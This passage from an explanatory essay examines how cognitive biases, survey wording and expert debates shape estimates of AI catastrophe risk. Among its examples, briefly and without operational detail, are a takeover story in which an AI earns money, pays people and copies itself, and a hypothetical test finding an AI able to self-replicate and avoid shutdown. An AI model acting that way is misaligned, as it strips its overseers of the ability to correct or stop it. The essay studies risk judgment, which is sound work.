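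Statistical training helped only when the comparison was obvious. In the best-known problem, participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. When the two statements were mixed into a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students with advanced courses in probability wrongly judged the second more likely, compared with 89% of undergraduates without that background. When graduate students with some statistics rated the statements in a more transparent version, only 36% made this mistake.

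This matters for AI scenarios because people rarely see one next to a less detailed version. A reader of a long story about an AI takeover isn't prompted to ask whether they would have given the outcome alone a lower probability. The physicians' results also suggest that expertise in machine learning wouldn't by itself protect a researcher from the error.

#### What a replication found

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated part of this work with 1,032 online participants, following up an earlier dispute about whether the fallacy was only a misunderstanding of the word "and". Each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. The average was about 10 for "bank tellers" and about 19 for "bank tellers and feminists". The less ambiguous wording "bank tellers and are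 feminists" gave about 20, so a misreading of "and" does not explain the result.

A second character, James, was a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family. Participants estimated that 18 in 100 people like him would be Republicans and that 15 in 100 would be Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the rule. The fallacy therefore occurs with some examples but not others, so adding detail may not always make an AI scenario more convincing.

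In Tversky and Kahneman's original work, students made fewer conjunction errors when asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. When asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had them and were over 55, 65% of students gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25% did so when the question was about numbers of men out of 100, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. The replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked about numbers out of 100, but the Linda effect remained, probably because each participant saw only one description. Counting cases probably helps people notice a contradiction when they can see both halves of it.

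### Why some stories hang together

The experiments so far measured probability. In *What plausibly affects plausibility?* (2004), Louise Connell and Mark Keane instead asked people to rate the plausibility of pairs of sentences that described short sequences of events. People gave the highest ratings when the first event caused the second. Pairs in which the second sentence described an attribute of something in the first came next, followed by pairs linked only in time, then unrelated pairs. Changing the words while keeping the events the same had no reliable effect on the ratings.

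*A Model of Plausibility* (2006) describes a computer model that tries to connect the events in a story using common-sense knowledge, then rates how well the story fits that knowledge. A story scores highly if many different pieces of the reader's knowledge support it, the explanation linking its events is simple, and the reader has to assume little that the story doesn't mention. The model's ratings closely matched people's ratings.

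Suppose a cup falls off a table and breaks. Readers can easily connect the two events because cups are fragile and floors are hard. If the cup falls off the table and melts, readers have to assume a fire or a furnace below. Adding "into the furnace" makes the story more plausible by sparing them that assumption, but it also makes the story more specific and therefore less likely, since very few cups fall into furnaces.

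Adding detail to an AI scenario can likewise make it seem more plausible while making it less probable. "An AI system takes over the world" leaves readers to work out how, and many will not think of a way. If the writer adds that the system earns money online, pays people to do physical work and copies itself to other computers, each step resembles something readers already know about, so the story seems more plausible. It is less probable than a takeover by any means, though, because it describes only one of the ways a takeover could happen.

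Under the model, a story can also become more plausible as readers' knowledge changes. A reader in 2026 who has seen AI agents write software, or who knows about the Hugging Face break-in, has to assume less than a reader in 2010 did. This change reflects real evidence about what AI can do, unlike the effect of a vivid detail. But Connell and Keane tested very short descriptions of everyday events, and readers may judge a long scenario about an unfamiliar technology differently.

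### Listing the ways something could happen

Adding a cause narrows an event. Listing examples of it, with "or anything else" at the end, leaves it exactly as broad as before, so the list should not change its probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that it usually does. They called this unpacking. On their theory people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

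P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. Unpacking A raises s(A), either by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten or by making those possibilities more salient.

Suppose someone gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 1 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" a support of 9. She will put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. If she then reads a list of routes to catastrophe, including engineered diseases, a sudden takeover and a slow loss of human influence, and the support for catastrophe doubles to 2, her estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If she instead reads a list of reasons why things might go well, and the support for no catastrophe doubles to 18, her estimate falls to 1/19, or about 5%. If she reads both lists, it stays at 10%. In this invented example, whoever writes the list can change her estimate by choosing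 which outcome to describe in detail.

#### Evidence from physicians

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list. On the long list, the same cases were divided between the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", which together received 69%. Gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

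In another experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each of them judged only one of four possible outcomes:

- He dies in hospital: 14%.
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year: 26%.
- He lives for between one and ten years: 55%.
- He lives for more than ten years: 69%.

The patient can have only one of these outcomes, but the averages add up to 164%. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about and too little to those that weren't spelled out. This didn't happen when there were only two outcomes. Among 149 medical students, half judged the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

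Unpacking can also change decisions. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, and then a reminder that many diagnoses were possible. 20% recommended a brain scan when the reminder mentioned only sinusitis, compared with 32% when it also mentioned several more serious conditions.

#### When a list backfires

Later work found that unpacking does not always raise an estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found no effect when the examples were typical of the category and lower estimates when they were atypical. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". One explanation is that people think about the listed examples instead of more common ones, such as heart disease, that would otherwise have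 come to mind.

Across six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, especially if people already had the details in mind. A longer description is harder to process, and people seem to take that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

The variety of the examples also affects how probable people judge an event to be. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 participants that compared lists of similar examples with lists of diverse ones. People gave a higher probability to an Italian businessman visiting "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to his visiting "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city".

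So someone who wants to convey how many ways AI could go wrong would probably do better to mention a cyberattack, an engineered disease and a gradual loss of influence than three kinds of robot uprising. An outlandish example could make the other scenarios seem less plausible if readers judge the whole category by it.

### Two opposite errors about AI

These results predict two errors. The first is to overrate a single detailed story, because each added causal link makes it more convincing but less probable. The second is to underrate the broader claim that AI will somehow cause a catastrophe, because most of the ways this could happen go undescribed. The same person can make both errors. She might give 3% to an AI catastrophe of any kind, then a week later give 5% to a takeover story she has just read. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, but the experiments don't show which.

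Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, has written about the first error himself. His essay *Burdensome Details* discusses the forecasters' estimates about Poland and suggests that the conjunction fallacy could lead futurists to produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* is open to this objection, even if its authors don't claim that events will follow it exactly.

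Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability through scenarios favours the success of a plan, which needs a series of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. This bias can make a deliberate takeover by an AI system seem too likely, because such a takeover is a plan that succeeds. It can also make a reassuring story seem too likely, such as one in which developers test each model, monitors catch bad behaviour and engineers fix the cause in time. Someone who finds that story convincing may not have thought about all the ways it could fail.

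The claim that these errors affect judgments about AI is an inference. The participants mostly read a sentence or a paragraph and answered at once, whereas a specialist may have thought about AI risk for years and heard many objections. The outcomes were also mostly of familiar kinds, unlike an AI catastrophe. Even if both errors occur, nobody knows which is larger, so the experiments give no reason to think that people's p(doom) figures are too high or too low overall.

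Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. For AI, that would mean comparing a detailed takeover story with an equally detailed one in which people keep control. It would also mean asking people to estimate the probability of catastrophe by any route, as well as by the route in the takeover story.

### Messages about AI

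In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

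The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This counts against a simple version of Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is scarce, in which more concern about one danger means less concern about another.

But Nordmann may have in mind the limited time of a parliamentary committee or the limited money of a foundation, rather than the attention of individuals, who can easily worry about two things at once. The experiments didn't test whether warnings about extinction change how institutions divide their time or budgets. They also measured responses to only a few headlines, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of news coverage.

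A rise in concern also does not show that people found a catastrophe more probable, since they may have felt worse about it while thinking it just as unlikely as before. An experiment on detail would need to measure judgments of probability and keep the outcome the same. One group could estimate the chance that AI permanently takes power from humans by 2050. A second group could estimate the chance that this happens after a cyberattack on power grids, and a third the chance that it happens through a cyberattack, an engineered disease, economic dependence or any other route. If the laboratory results carry over to AI, the first group should give the lowest average estimate, although its question is as broad as the third group's and broader than the second's.

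## Surveys of researchers and the public

A large survey of AI researchers came close to that experiment, because it happened to ask some of them about a broad outcome and others about one route to it. Surveys are also the usual evidence for claims about what experts or ordinary people think of AI risk, so it matters who answered and what they were asked.

### Early surveys of researchers

In 2021, organisers sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% probability among five scenarios and "other". In three scenarios, powerful misaligned systems took control of the future. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI made worse.

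The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Despite the similar medians, few individual respondents considered the scenarios about equally likely. Most respondents (77%) gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also weren't sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

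Because respondents had to assume a catastrophe, the results don't show how likely one is. The definition was also broad. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including a nuclear war that better AI would have prevented. The organisers later agreed that they should have made this clearer.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six top venues the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. They got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Most respondents received one of three questions at random about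 the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third probability can't be higher than the first. Yet its median was twice as high, and the gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians. AI researchers answering a question about AI thus showed the same pattern Tversky and Kahneman found with the invasion of Poland, and again we can't tell which number is wrong.

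For a separate question, nearly all respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

### One survey, several headlines

Writers have cited different numbers from these surveys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reports that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the mean estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years, 14.4%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the 2022 survey, in which 48% gave an extremely bad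 outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% a year later.

These numbers and the median of 5% are all accurate. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. No single number describes what AI researchers think, because their answers vary so widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question in the table ran from 0% to 70%.

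Kauk asked 241 AI language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that researchers agree on it.

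### Who answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined after reading the questions, because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

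Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of people who saw the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part out of alarm. Their median was still 5%.

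This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied, most of whom probably didn't see any of the questions. If they were only half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which would be a very strong bias, the share among everyone contacted would still be about 22%, compared with 38% among respondents. Concern about catastrophe would then be a minority view in the field, though still a common one.

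### Does familiarity cause concern?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs that lead experts to different estimates of existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers.

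Respondents rated how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to protect itself and gain resources. Most arguments for a sudden takeover depend on this claim, yet 63% of these experts had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

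Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other. The few safety researchers in the sample knew the safety terms best and were by far the most concerned, so they may account for much of this correlation.

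Similarly, researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Full-time specialists give even higher estimates. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, conducted in February 2026, 59 attendees of an AI safety event gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

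These results could mean that the arguments persuade people who study them. They could also mean that people who are already worried choose to study the arguments, while those who quickly dismiss them work on something else.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to expose people to the arguments and see what changes. Field tried this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings: three warnings about powerful technology and one ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 20 for each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from knowing the literature.

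A longer exposure had more effect on a different audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after. It asked them to estimate the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

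| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' answers changed most, as would be expected if the arguments were new to them. The fall among the experts comes from two people. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the paper. People answered minutes after hearing him, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

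Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was already in the 40–60% range, far above the 5% of AI researchers, even allowing for the question's assumption that nobody restrains the companies. People who attend a weekday evening talk about extinction are not typical, so concerned people do seek out the arguments. The arguments probably also make some newcomers more concerned. How much each effect contributes to the correlation among researchers is unknown. A better study would randomly assign people to a proper course on the subject, including its critics, and survey them again months later. It would still measure only how persuasive the arguments are, and bad arguments can persuade people too.

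### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. These four groups of experts gave much the same forecasts in the first three rounds, though members of each group disagreed widely. This counts against the idea that a person's view of AI mostly reflects their profession.

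In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

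| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These numbers aren't comparable with the AI Impacts ones, because the definitions cover different events. The AI Impacts definition includes people gradually and permanently losing power to AI, even if nobody dies, but excludes an AI-designed disease that kills a billion people if civilisation then recovers. LEAP's definition includes the second scenario but not the first.

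In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after a smaller disaster. Some expected it to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

The slow case now looks less realistic. In the institute's fuller description, from 2025, AI rarely finds workable new solutions to hard problems even in 2030, and people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. But Kestin and Soares point out that by March 2026 AI had contributed new results to theoretical physics, and that it became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than ten years before forecasters expected. The panel estimated a higher chance of catastrophe if progress is faster, so the right-hand column is now more relevant.

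### Worry and likelihood among the public

Most polls of the public measure worry. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all of them.

The 73% of Americans who are concerned that AI could threaten human survival do not necessarily expect it to. A parent may worry about a child being kidnapped while knowing that it almost never happens, and someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% has good reason to be very concerned. Specialists' answers can be ambiguous in the same way. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues point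 out that respondents may consider a scenario disastrous, likely, or both.

LEAP asked both experts and the public about the likelihood of a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the public only 35%. The public also expected less AI progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts in the first three rounds. Americans can apparently be worried about AI while expecting it to have smaller effects, good or bad, than experts do.

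Some polls measure support for making AI risk a priority, not how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. People can agree because they think extinction is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but worth some precaution.

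Feelings about AI also differ between regions. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Excitement does not necessarily reflect a low estimate of danger. Among the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, those who took their first degree in Asia gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in North America and Europe, though researchers' views may differ from the general public's.

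Insiders and the public differ partly over how capable they expect AI to become. Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the comparison in October. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In Nordmann's terms, they disagree about how plausible the imagined world is. Employees know what is in development, but they also have an interest in believing that it will succeed.

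### How the question changes the answer

Asking directly for a probability removes the ambiguity of "concerned", but the answer still depends heavily on how the question is asked. The most extreme example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on a forecasting tournament it had held the year before. The institute asked college graduates in two ways how likely human extinction was by 2100:

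- People who gave a percentage had a median answer of 5%.
- Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues report a nearly million-fold gap for existential risk from AI in particular.

Either format could mislead. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but writes 1% to mean "hardly any chance" overstates it by a factor of 10,000. The lightning example suggests that the answer should be tiny. The second group rated the end of humanity as 50 times less likely than a death by lightning, but probably few of them had compared the two carefully. Because the format and the examples changed together, the experiment doesn't show which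 mattered more.

Grace doubts that this undermines her surveys. She argues that a researcher who privately thinks 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a minuscule number. If encountering examples of rare events lowered estimates, people who have thought a lot about AI risk should give lower numbers than others, but theirs are slightly higher. These are reasonable arguments about how researchers use percentages, but they don't show what the same researchers would write if given the lightning example and asked for "1 in X".

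The wording of a question affects AI researchers' forecasts. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

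#### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In its 2025 launch post, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers who checked the question found that panelists had instead predicted how the panel would judge AI progress at the end of 2030. Each panelist had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then estimated what percentage of the panel would pick each one as the best match for what had happened.

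Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She therefore predicts that 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, of the panel will choose "rapid". A second expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 26% of the panel will mistakenly call it rapid. He also answers 26%, although he sees no chance of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so some of the answers may be ordinary probabilities rather than predictions of the panel's choices.

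The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI did about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots made coffee in some homes. Panelists could not choose a scenario with less progress than that, and the slow scenario's label may have led them to see a large advance as the minimum.

Staff at the institute replied that "best match" covered slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. They had asked about the panel's future vote because they could check that prediction in 2030, whereas people might never agree on whether progress had been "rapid". They also noted that this was one of 18 questions and didn't affect their main findings. But they accepted that they had misreported it, and *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the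 rapid scenario.

The correction was right. The complaint about the slow scenario looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least for software, given what AI agents can now do. The 2026 catastrophe question avoids the voting problem by asking for probabilities directly, but it still relies on descriptions of slow and rapid progress that two experts may interpret quite differently.

### What one percentage can support

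Half of the researchers who answered the first AI Impacts question in 2023 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. This shows that many researchers consider such an outcome plausible, and it refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. Grace considers refuting that claim one of the main uses of her surveys.

A survey estimate of 5% doesn't show that the chance is about 5%, and nobody should use it in a calculation as though it were a measurement. With a world population of 8 billion, the college graduates' answers imply 400 million expected deaths in one question format and about 530 deaths in the other. An official who multiplied probability by consequences would treat the risk as the most urgent problem on Earth under the first figure and would hardly notice it under the second.

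Comparisons within a survey are safer, because a quirk of the format probably affects both sides. LEAP's experts may have misjudged the risk in both columns of their table, but they clearly believe that rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely. For the same reason, changes over time are informative if the question doesn't change. The median answer to the first AI Impacts question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by 13 years or more.

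A percentage also leaves out what the respondent assumes people will do about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection to p(doom) figures in general on their website. Two people may give the same high number, one because she thinks a catastrophe can't be prevented and the other because he thinks governments could easily prevent it but won't bother. An official would want to know which of them is right before deciding what to do.

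## Structured debates between forecasters and concerned experts

Survey respondents rarely have to defend their estimates to someone who thinks those estimates are absurd. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought superforecasters and specialists together to argue over their estimates, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023.

### The 2022 tournament

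The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. The two groups then worked together in mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's forecasts and reasons. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

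Nobody can be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes this method for questions that nobody can score against reality. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict each other's answers than to estimate the truth. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI catastrophe, where evidence is thin. In any later tournament, people could also guess a number near the published medians.

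In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Specialists were also more pessimistic about other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the two groups differed most over AI. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

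Critics suggested that the participants hadn't argued properly. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them, perhaps including some of the "AI experts", had never heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion declined over the months.

### Eight weeks of argument

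*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the two groups is weak evidence of how far forecasters and AI specialists differ in general.

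Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The definition excludes a world in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of comfortable humans. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they decided that AI might take over without killing everyone.

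The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most sceptics questioned specialists in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
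|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after GPT-4's release, not because a sceptic had persuaded them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error.

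In a final survey, each side could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement in their views. Sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants argued that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, that competition makes companies careless, and that survival would require many things to go right. Both sides were thus treating an outcome as a long chain of requirements, which, as Soares pointed out in his reply to Carlsmith, can make either extinction or survival look improbable.

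A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project said that the sceptics left out the argument about survival when they summarised the concerned side's arguments. If that is right, the sceptics may have understood the other side a little less well than the organisers concluded.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organisers then developed four questions further and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and said what they would think about AI catastrophe if the event happened.

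A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's mind. If an AI system killed a million people next year, almost everyone would become more worried, but a person who considers that event nearly impossible expects to learn little by waiting for it. The scores therefore account for both how much each answer would change a person's estimate and how likely that answer is.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, she will raise her estimate to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average to her current 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). She can expect to be less uncertain once she learns whether the event happens, but she can't expect her estimate to fall on average, since in that case she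 should lower it now.

A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. For the participant in the example, the calculation runs as follows:

- Before the answer, her uncertainty is H(0.25), or 0.811 bits.
- After it, her uncertainty will on average be 0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297), or 0.769 bits.
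- The answer therefore removes 0.042 bits, which is about 5% of the original 0.811.

An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits of her uncertainty, so the question is about 5% as informative as the oracle. In the matching example, a sceptic starts with an estimate of 1%. An alarming event with a 20% chance would raise his estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%, so the question is about 9% as informative as the oracle. At least half of the people in each group had at least one question that was 5–10% or more as informative as an oracle.

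#### The best crux

A second score measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

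It is mathematically hard to narrow a disagreement by much. Suppose two people disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe but agree that some other event has a 30% chance of happening. Each person's current estimate of the risk is the average of the estimates they would hold after learning whether the event happened, weighted by the chance of each outcome. The expected gap between them therefore equals the current gap, unless one outcome would reverse which of them has the higher estimate. So a question can usually narrow the expected gap only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is.

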